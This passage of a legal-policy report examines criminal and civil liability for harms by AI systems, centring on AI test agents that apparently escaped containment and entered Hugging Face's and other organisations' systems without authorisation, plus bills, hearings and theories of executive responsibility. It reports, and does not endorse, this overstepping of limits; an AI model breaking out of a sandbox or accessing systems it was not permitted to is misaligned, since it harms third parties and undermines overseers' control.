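| Cruise, 2023 | Nobody in the car | Chief executive resigned, nine others dismissed | About $2.1 million in penalties, permits suspended |
| Character.AI | None | Two founders settled, terms unknown | Settled, later bankrupt |
| OpenAI (Florida, Texas, Raine) | None | Altman sued, no ruling on his liability | Sued, no ruling on its liability |
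| X and Grok, France | None | Musk and Yaccarino summoned, no known conviction | Under investigation |
| Kubient | None | Chief executive imprisoned for a year and a day | No known charges |
| Nate | None | Founder charged, no known verdict | Ran out of money |

Where an AI system physically hurt someone, the criminal convictions went to the people behind the wheel, and the largest known bill went to a company. The worst confirmed outcome for an executive in those cases was losing a job. The only executive in the table known to have gone to prison was imprisoned for a fraud that would have been a crime without any AI. So far, chief executives have not been the liability sinks for harm done by AI, which weakens the claim that their purpose is to absorb that liability.

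Nine cases are far too few to establish a rule, and these are the ones that made the news. Four of them involve cars, where the law already tended to hold drivers responsible. Only three individuals in the table have criminal convictions, so one verdict against Altman or Saniger would change the pattern considerably. The chatbot lawsuits matter most because there is no driver to blame, and courts have barely begun to decide them.

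## Can anyone be convicted when an AI agent does what would be a crime?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without permission. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had done much the same to three other organisations. A person who did this on purpose would be committing a federal crime, but prosecutors are not known to have charged anyone over either company's tests.

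At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked listeners to imagine replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But the substitution adds a human being who meant to break in, which is the one thing prosecutors lack.

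### Access, authorisation and intent

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. A person commits its broadest offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Prosecutors don't have to prove malice or profit. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, an article on the legal news site Above the Law, finds every element of the offence in OpenAI's own announcement, but concludes that the company and its staff have "a very good case that they are not criminally responsible". Both can be true because no single defendant seems to meet all the elements.

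Access is the easiest element to prove. The agents entered Hugging Face's computers and took information, and the statute covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A person can access a computer through a program, so the engineer who started the test could not avoid liability just because he or she never connected to Hugging Face's servers directly. A chief executive who neither ran nor ordered the test did not access anything, even through a program.

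Authorisation has to come from whoever controls the computer, and Hugging Face gave none. The question is harder when an agent has one person's permission but not another's. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a civil case in which Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser logged in to Amazon accounts and shopped for customers who had given it their passwords. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a halt, but at the end of July 2026 the order was on hold pending an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge gave more weight to Perplexity's continuing after a clear refusal than to whether a human had directed each visit. Hugging Face had not given OpenAI any such refusal before OpenAI's agents broke in.

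The case against OpenAI's staff fails for lack of intent. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to do well on a hacking test and had tried to confine them to a closed system. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

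The agents themselves were certainly trying to get in. Above the Law cites the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge a system's intent by how it functions, regardless of whether it has a mind. On that view, an agent could meet all three elements, but a prosecutor could not charge it because an AI system is not a legal person.

Under the federal rule, a company is guilty when an employee commits the offence at work, but no OpenAI employee appears to have done so. To convict the company through its AI agents, a court would have to accept both that software can have criminal intent and that it counts as an employee, as Diamantis has proposed. No court is known to have accepted either claim in a criminal case.

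The collective-knowledge theory doesn't help prosecutors much. If one team knew that the agents' safeguards were off and another knew that the test system still had a link to the outside, a jury could combine what they knew, but that would not establish intent, because no employee intended a break-in. The responsible corporate officer doctrine would not make the chief executive liable either, since it covers offences such as selling contaminated food, not hacking.

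| Possible defendant | Access | No authorisation | Intent | Can a court convict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if judged by how it functions | No, it is not a legal person |
| The engineer who ran the test | Arguably, through the agent | Yes | No, on OpenAI's account | Probably not |
| The company | Only if the law attributes the access to it | Yes | None that an employee held | Probably not |
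| The chief executive | Only if he or she took part | Yes | None without knowledge of the break-in | No, on the known facts |

### What Robert Morris intended

A court has already convicted someone whose program behaved in a way he did not intend. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. He meant it to spread widely without drawing attention, and said he wanted to expose weaknesses in computer security. But it copied itself faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites across the country.

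At the time, the CFAA made it an offence to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby cause at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued on appeal that the prosecution also had to prove he intended the loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. It upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

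The ruling helps a prosecutor because the court treated the program's intrusions as Morris's own, even though he did not direct it from one computer to the next. It also did not matter that the damage was accidental. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) therefore cites the case in support of a possible charge over the July incidents.

But Morris built his program to enter other people's computers, and that was the intention the court required. OpenAI's test was supposed to keep its agents out of other people's computers. *Morris* would be a strong precedent if an engineer deliberately released an agent to break into outside systems and it caused more damage than expected, but its reasoning favours the defence when the break-in itself is an accident.

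### Why recklessness isn't enough

The stronger accusation against OpenAI is that it was reckless, meaning it consciously took an unreasonable risk, or at least negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI reduced the agents' safeguards, gave them a hacking task, and relied on a barrier that failed.

Cohen and colleagues think this creates a plausible theory of criminal liability. They point to section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which mentions recklessness. But the text they quote applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional. The next paragraph requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but it also requires intentional access, so neither paragraph covers an engineer who was merely careless.

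Cohen and colleagues also rely on a 2021 civil ruling, *Bowen v. Porsche*. A customer alleged that a software update had damaged a car, and the judge found the allegations of intent adequate. But Porsche had meant to send the update to the cars, so the case has the same limitation as *Morris*.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI was reckless at all. Above the Law compares the test to a crash test, where engineers have to take the brakes off. Companies usually remove safeguards to find out how dangerous a model could be, and OpenAI had tried to contain this one. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a crash-test operator is also expected to build a strong wall. An investigator would want to know what OpenAI's staff had been told about the barrier's weaknesses, and whether anyone had asked for a better one.

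Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness. Under the US Supreme Court's 2011 *Global-Tech* ruling, defendants are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird suggests this could matter if a company deploys a powerful agent and deliberately avoids finding out how it gets its results. The theory is less useful against a company that was running a test to find out.

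A second or third incident would be harder to defend. By the time of the September hearing, companies had disclosed further intrusions by their models, including into government websites. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it hadn't known this might happen. Knowledge of earlier incidents is persuasive evidence of recklessness, but it does not establish intent. If one test in a hundred ends in a break-in, an engineer who starts another test knows there is a risk, but doesn't know that this test will end that way and presumably hopes it won't. If nine tests in ten ended in a break-in and the engineer carried on, a jury might reasonably doubt that the result was unintended.

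Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the Attorney General to give priority to enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers. It did not change what prosecutors must prove. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make an investigation more likely, but it cannot create a new federal crime, because only Congress has that power.

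### Using an innocent agent

Someone who deliberately uses software to break in has no such defence. Criminal law has long held people guilty of crimes they commit through someone who doesn't know what is going on. If a poisoner hands a nurse doctored medicine and the unsuspecting nurse gives it to a patient, who dies, the poisoner is guilty of murder and the nurse is an innocent agent. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if the person causing it did it directly.

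A person who orders an AI agent to hack is much like the poisoner. A court would probably not even need the rule about innocent agents, since the law treats software as a tool. But in the Hugging Face incident, the software pursued the break-in without the knowledge of the humans who had set it going. The innocent-agent rule transfers responsibility for an act to a person who already has a guilty mind, so it can't supply a guilty mind when no human had one.

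Suppose the heater company uses an AI agent for market research, and the agent breaks into a rival's server and copies its safety tests. The result depends on what the chief executive asked for:

- If the chief executive told the agent to break in, he or she is guilty of hacking, and so is the company.
- If the chief executive said to get the tests by any means, having heard that the agent had broken into a supplier's server a month earlier, a prosecutor has a reasonable case. The evidence would be the instruction and the warning.
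- If the chief executive asked for a summary of public information and had no reason to expect trouble, neither has committed the offence.

These correspond roughly to Alston & Bird's three scenarios. The firm adds that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could weaken the defence in the third scenario. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, the reasons for it and who approved it. Such a record could show that the company took the risk seriously, but it would also let a prosecutor identify who had accepted the risk.

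### The British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same gap. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The physical part is even easier to prove than in America, because an engineer who starts a test has caused a computer to perform a function, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anybody got in. But the engineer must have intended to gain access.

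Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intent appears to be missing, and that the Act may not cover the reckless or negligent release of a system that can do serious harm. Section 3 of the Act punishes recklessness about damaging a computer or its data but, as under the CFAA, the defendant must still have known that they were acting without authorisation. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 would not fill the gap either, because it makes a company guilty only if a senior manager committed the offence.

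### The Senate hearing

On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived the previous Friday. The five people listed on the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) page came from research groups, a university and a security firm, so no developer had to explain its decisions under oath.

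*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes the rule Hawley wanted, "if you break it, you pay for it". The rule is about compensation and doesn't require a crime.

Ohm also spoke mainly about civil law. He said victims could already use state negligence and product-liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he saw a place for criminal law too, but thought hacking statutes were limited by an intent requirement written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

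LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested giving victims a right to sue under the CFAA when an AI agent carries out an attack. The CFAA already lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so they face the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. Ohm's proposal would make a difference only if it removed the intent requirement.

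Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the CFAA to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley said the bill targets reckless design and deployment.

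Under the bill, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable only if it knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage. The operator's test makes little sense as reported, since recklessness is normally a person's attitude to a risk. The bill may instead require the operator to act knowingly or recklessly.

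The words "should have known" describe negligence, a lower standard than the recklessness Hawley spoke of. Any capable general-purpose model can now do some hacking, and its developer knows that, so the first condition would nearly always be met. A developer's guilt would then depend on whether a jury thought its safeguards were reasonable. Juries decide nearly the same question in ordinary negligence cases, but here they could convict the developer.

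It is less clear whether the bill would apply to individuals. Murphy said executives could go to prison if their products did harm. The existing CFAA applies to "whoever" breaks it, which covers both people and companies. But the developer of a model is normally a company, and news accounts of the bill mention no separate offence for the company's executives. Unless the bill contains one, a prosecutor would probably have to show that a particular executive took part in the failure, for instance by refusing to pay for a safeguard the engineers had asked for.

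It is also unclear whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, says the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse describes it as planned. Congress is not known to have voted on it, and any bill not enacted by early January 2027 will lapse.

### The suit against OpenAI in California

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face incident, accusing it of violating the state's computer-access law. The group seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the incident was serious. No ruling is known.

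LASST has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, and California's AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted autonomously. But the state's computer-access law generally covers people who act "knowingly", so OpenAI can still argue that nobody there knew. The law also gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, so LASST will probably have to explain why it, rather than Hugging Face, is entitled to bring the claim.

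If LASST won, the injunction could matter more than damages. A court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an injunction, and can also punish an executive who knowingly helps it disobey. The company would also know in advance exactly what it must prevent. Even so, a judge might hesitate to issue an order that mostly repeats existing law.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

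### Crimes that involve chatbots

The GUARD Act, another of Hawley's bills, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). As introduced in October 2025, it set a maximum fine of $100,000 per offence and no prison sentence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The full Senate is not known to have passed it.

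The bill avoids the difficulty about intent by defining the crime differently. The text on Bill Sponsor makes it unlawful to design, develop or offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it poses a risk of soliciting minors in these ways. A company commits the offence by offering a product whose danger it knew about or consciously ignored, even if nobody there wanted the chatbot to say what it said or knew about the conversation. Congress could similarly make it a crime to run an agent while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will break into other people's computers.

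Florida is investigating whether OpenAI committed a crime under existing law in connection with the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, a person is accused of carrying out the attack. OpenAI could be guilty only of helping him, and an accomplice normally has to intend that the crime take place. A chatbot's answers to a gunman's questions do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting or knew he was planning one.

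The investigation was still under way on 8 September 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*), and no charges are known to have followed. That same day Uthmeier, the attorney general, proposed a law creating criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). A prosecutor with a strong charge under the present law would have less need of a new one, though he may simply want a clearer law for future cases.

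### A gap in the law, or punishment for accidents?

The case for a new offence starts with Diamantis's worry that companies can reduce their liability by replacing people with software. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, the employee would have been guilty, and probably the company too, but probably nobody is guilty when an agent does it.

A victim doesn't need a conviction to recover its losses, which is one argument that civil law is enough. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems and hire outside specialists, and it could ask OpenAI to pay for that. In many American states, however, negligence law doesn't normally compensate purely financial losses, and a court might treat the cost of investigating a break-in as one. A victim may also prefer not to sue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the response and is not known to have brought a claim.

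It can also be hard to decide whom to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility may be divided among the company that made the model, the cloud provider that hosted it, the business that built an agent on it and the user who set the task. The problem is more serious for a criminal statute, because a vague definition of "operator" could expose an unsuspecting customer to prosecution.

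The best argument against a new crime is that it could discourage companies from looking for incidents and from testing their models. Anthropic found its three incidents by going back through the records of its own tests, and two of the organisations had not noticed that anything was wrong. If a careless test were a crime, the company's lawyers might have advised against looking. Developers might also run fewer tests of dangerous abilities, and so learn less about which safeguards a model needs. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the first problem, but Ohm told the hearing that none exists at present.

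Bailey told Johnson that computer-crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and that it was unclear whether amending the CFAA would help. A rule written specifically for AI agents could become outdated quickly. A general offence of recklessly releasing a program that breaks into other people's computers would avoid this problem, and it would also have covered something like Morris's program.

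An offence based on recklessness seems easier to justify than one based on what a developer should have known. It would leave honest mistakes to the civil courts, but punish a company that had watched its agents break out repeatedly and kept running them behind the same weak barrier. It probably would not have led to a conviction over the first incident at OpenAI, unless somebody there had been warned that the barrier might fail.

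Even then, a crime that only companies could commit might change little. If a break-in cost the victim $2 million, the general federal rule would allow a fine of up to $4 million, twice the loss, which is small for a leading AI developer. The company might also lose government contracts, and the conviction would damage its reputation. But the main thing criminal law can add to a damages claim is the threat of prison, which would have no effect unless the offence also applied to the people who decided to take the risk.

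## Should chief executives answer personally for what their AI systems do?

Drafting a law that could send executives to prison over their AI systems would be fairly easy. It is harder to say whether the law would be fair to them or make the systems safer.

### The responsibility gap

People are normally responsible only for what they control and understand. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) says that a responsible person must know the relevant facts, decide freely and have other options. When an ordinary machine causes harm, these conditions usually settle who is to blame. If a candle burns down a house during proper use, the user is responsible because everybody knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

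A machine that learns fits neither case. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted what it would do. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either accept the gap or give up the machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

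*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Developers, deployers and users each lack complete control over an agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, draws a harsher conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. Blaming the programmers for choices the aircraft learned to make would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

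That leaves the commanding officer, whose position is closest to a chief executive's. Armies hold an officer responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk by giving the order to fire. Sparrow thinks this comparison may be close enough if the weapon is merely unpredictable, but he thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer if the weapon really chooses its own targets. He believes a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death, and concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem.

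Sparrow's argument does little to excuse executives. If he is right that nobody could answer for what a machine does, then nobody should deploy it. And today's commercial systems seem closer to the artillery shell. People usually complain that these systems are unpredictable, and the person who approves their release knows that.

### What the executive did choose

The heater company's chief executive chooses whether to sell heaters controlled by an AI model and how well to test them, though not the temperature in anybody's house. In a footnote, Matthias similarly concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) approves of rules that follow an action from provider to deployer to overseer and give each the share of responsibility it can bear.

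The law also does not require complete control in other areas. John Park could not watch every shelf in 16 warehouses, but he could have sent someone to inspect them after the first warning. If the heater's model stopped learning before sale, the company could at least test the exact software its customers would use. Lack of control over the system is therefore a weak defence for an executive who was in charge of testing it.

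Tracing the harm back to these choices changes what the executive is guilty of. Suppose two chief executives each approve a heater that their staff have not tested in very cold houses. One company sells only in a mild climate, and nothing happens. The other sells in Minnesota, and a family dies. Both executives made the same mistake, so if the law punishes the decision to release, their penalties should be fairly similar, but the public will want the second executive to get a much heavier one.

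Danaher named this mismatch in his 2016 paper *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. People who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and he cites experiments suggesting that this desire is deep-seated. But he argues that people deserve punishment only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and often nobody behind a robot did. Even when somebody is at fault, the blame may be divided among so many team members that no one's share matches the harm. Strict liability or a public insurance fund can compensate the victim, but neither makes anyone deserve prison. Danaher fears that people will find a scapegoat instead, or lose respect for the law.

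Danaher considers closing the gap by making senior managers answer for robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Managers would know the rule before they entered the business, which makes it fairer, and they might be more careful about what they released. His main objection is the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed after the Second World War for atrocities by troops he had allegedly lost contact with. Many people think that verdict was unjust, and a similar rule for executives could produce similar verdicts. He also worries that the rule would slow down useful inventions and wouldn't work for robots built by loose networks of people with no obvious leader. That last problem hardly arises with the companies that build the most capable AI models, because their leaders are well known.

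In the experimental study *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held the developer responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading part. They also judged a developer that ignored its safety tests for profit about as harshly as one that had run no tests at all. Criminal law often treats the two very differently, because only the first knew of the danger. A law that punishes only executives who knew of the danger would therefore disappoint many people, though that alone would not make it unjust.

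### Overseers who cannot oversee

Legislators often respond to the gap by requiring a human to supervise the machine. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that these laws require someone to be present but don't ensure that person can do the job. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, a robot led people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe one, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. People's attention also fades when a machine nearly always works. And a supervisor may be unable to check the machine's findings, as when a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, then asks a doctor to review its results.

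Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge". The criticism is slightly unfair to the EU's AI Act. *The Conscience Fallacy* points out that the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the competence and authority for the task. But even a competent overseer with full authority can stop paying attention after six uneventful months.

Htin would hold a deployer negligent if it did not design the overseer's job around the limits of human attention and train staff for when the system fails. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard.

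A chief executive can't inspect a neural network any better than the doctor can, so making an executive swear that a model has no faults would be just as meaningless. Unlike the doctor, the chief executive can hire people who know how to test the model, give them enough time, and let them stop a launch. It is fair to hold executives responsible for doing those things, but much less fair to punish them for a fault that a properly funded team missed.

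### Would personal risk make executives more careful?

Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues from experience that personal accountability would change how chief executives behave. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and says his legal responsibility for their safety kept him awake at night. It made him worry about dangers that were not on any checklist, and made sure he heard about problems before his managers could play them down. He thinks holding only the company responsible is not enough, because companies treat fines as one more expense.

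Tsetis discloses that he invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. These investments give him no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for tougher rules, though he does expect accountability to win customers' trust. The bigger weakness in his argument is that his evidence comes from a different kind of law. Supplements fall under American food and drug law, where an executive who knew nothing about a violation can be convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Tsetis wants a milder rule for AI, which would mainly apply to leaders who release a system despite knowing of a serious risk, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems.

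Executives have a strong reason to look for problems if a court can convict them without proving that they knew, but they may prefer not to look if the law requires that proof. If fear did make Tsetis more careful at Nutrafol, that supports a stricter law than the one he asks for.

He also overstates the gap when he writes that nothing yet holds the people at the top personally accountable. A chief executive who directs a wrongful act can already be liable under general law, which is the basis of Florida's suit against Sam Altman. He is on firmer ground about the rules written specifically for AI:

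- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large developers will need an independent audit every year.
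- The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

The three state laws place these duties on the developer, and none is known to penalise an executive personally. Company leaders signed the accord, but signing a voluntary promise on a company's behalf does not make anyone liable for breaking it. The accord might still matter indirectly, because the ordinary law of fraud would apply if a company told investors that it was keeping its promises and its chief executive knew that it was not.

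SB 53's requirement for internal safety reporting may affect individuals more than its fines do. A large developer must give its safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously, and must pass those reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A chief executive who had received such a report would find it hard to claim in court that nobody had warned them.

The size of the fines supports Tsetis's complaint. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. For a company at the threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, like $200 for somebody who earns $100,000. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002 percent. A developer that made an extra $20 million by launching a month early would still have $19 million after paying the maximum fine. It might also have to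 pay damages, which could be far larger, but only if the early launch hurt someone who then sued and won.

Fining chief executives personally would not always deter them. A $1 million fine would take only 0.01% of the wealth of a founder worth $10 billion. Only a ban from running companies or a prison sentence is likely to deter someone that rich.

### What happened when executives had to sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made executives certify their companies' financial reports, so its effects offer some evidence of how executives respond to personal risk. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, compared two ways of making profits look better than they are. A company can change its accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or change its operations, for instance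 by cutting research to save money this year. Manipulation through estimates had increased steadily since 1987 and fell significantly after the Act, but manipulation through operations, which had been declining, rose.

After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, companies apparently switched to a way of manipulating earnings that was harder to punish. The Act also tightened auditing and followed notorious scandals, so the certification requirement may have had little to do with the switch. The pattern is still a warning for AI, because if executives had to vouch for their safety reports, some might run fewer tests instead of hiding bad results.

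Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a certification separate from the one in section 906, which carries criminal penalties. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, reviewed five years of enforcement and found that the Securities and Exchange Commission seldom pursued a false section 302 certificate unless there was also fraud or a serious accounting irregularity.

### What changed in British banking

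Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a closer model because it makes named people responsible for particular risks. When the regime began in 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that it was deterring some bankers from senior posts and leading others to play down their importance. In *Held to account*, AIMA, a trade association for investment funds, warned of a "brain drain".

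The exodus does not seem to have happened. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry about the regime's first eight years. The interviewees generally thought it had made little difference to recruitment, and the study found no support for stories of candidates demanding "danger money". However, interviews with people who work under the regime will tend to miss anyone it deterred.

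The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed firms and senior managers on whether the regime had improved behaviour. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94 percent of the senior managers who responded and 96 percent of the firms said it had. The PRA advised caution about the results because regulated firms were answering their own regulator. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the industry's 1,500 or so institutions.

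The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, got a less flattering result when it asked bank employees whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. In 2016, 58 percent agreed, and in 2019, 66 percent did. The survey expanded between those years, so the rise may reflect a change in who answered rather than a real improvement.

In about four and a half years, firms notified the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) of disciplinary action against senior managers only 16 times, across roughly 7,850 senior posts. The PRA also could not show that the Senior Managers Regime had led firms to cut executives' pay more often.

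The clearest change was in record-keeping. Hickman and Brener's interviewees said firms now document their decisions better, and some thought managers made them more conscientiously. Others complained that managers "lawyer up" and avoid risks to protect themselves. The full study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025), reports agreement that accountability had improved but mixed opinions about culture. The interviewees seemed to care little about the low number of penalties, except for the signal it sends.

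Nearly all of this evidence is opinion, and nobody compared the banks with similar firms outside the regime. Still, it suggests that naming a responsible person in advance gets that person's attention even when punishment is rare. It is much less clear whether that attention goes into preventing harm or preparing a defence. Either way, better records would be valuable in an AI company, because investigators need to know who saw which test results and when.

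One conviction could also end the search for causes, as Thompson observed of ritual resignations. The risk may be greater with a criminal trial than with a resignation, because engineers who fear prosecution have good reason to say nothing. Air accident investigators partly avoid this problem by keeping their inquiry separate from any decision about blame. American law does not let people suing for damages use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report as evidence. Legislators could protect investigations of AI accidents in the same way, whatever they decide about executives.

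### Petrin's case for judging the company

Petrin expects the law to move away from personal liability altogether, because AI will make it harder to trace harm to one person's mistake. He would therefore give companies their own duty to use AI safely, which a company could breach even if no employee had done anything wrong. Courts would judge managers as stewards, mainly by whether they had set up suitable systems and controls, and much less by their part in a particular decision. He also doubts that having a human decide will always be wise once AI is capable enough.

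This would spare claimants from having to find a guilty individual, and it suits the many accidents to which a hundred people each contributed a little. It also addresses the responsibility gap, since a company can fail to test its products properly even if each employee's share of the failure is small. But it does not answer Tsetis's objection, because shareholders would bear the cost and the people who took the risk might lose nothing.

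The test for managers could also become too easy to pass. Boeing's safety committee helped its directors in court, although it had not prevented the 2024 blowout. A court that looked only for committees and written policies would reward companies for producing them. It would do better to check whether the controls worked, for example by looking at how often the safety team had delayed a launch.

Some evidence suggests that approved controls protect the people in charge. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires many companies to assess their financial controls. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore found that after the Act, companies bound by section 404 became less likely to replace their chief executives when they had to correct their accounts, while similar companies that were exempt became more likely to. One explanation is that a company whose controls already meet a legal standard has less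 need to reassure investors by dismissing its chief executive. If AI safety audits had the same effect, companies would have less reason to use chief executives as scapegoats, but a few who were at fault might also keep their jobs.

### Four possible rules

Petrin's approach is compatible with personal liability, because a law can make the company pay for an accident and still punish an executive who hid the danger. Most current proposals in Congress focus on companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models, and for liability and criminal penalties for companies. The Hawley–Murphy bill may go further, but it is unclear whether it covers individual executives.

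The table applies four possible rules to three versions of the heater fire.

| Rule | The chief executive knew of the fault and hid it | The chief executive never asked for test results | Thorough testing had found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed safety certificate | Liable for a false certificate | Liable if the certificate says that he or she read the results | Not liable |
| Named responsible manager | Liable if named, and otherwise only for taking part | Liable if named, for not taking reasonable steps | Not liable |
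| Liability for knowing concealment | Liable | Not liable, unless he or she deliberately avoided finding out | Not liable |
| Strict liability for the company, with compulsory insurance | Company and insurer pay | Company and insurer pay | Company and insurer pay |

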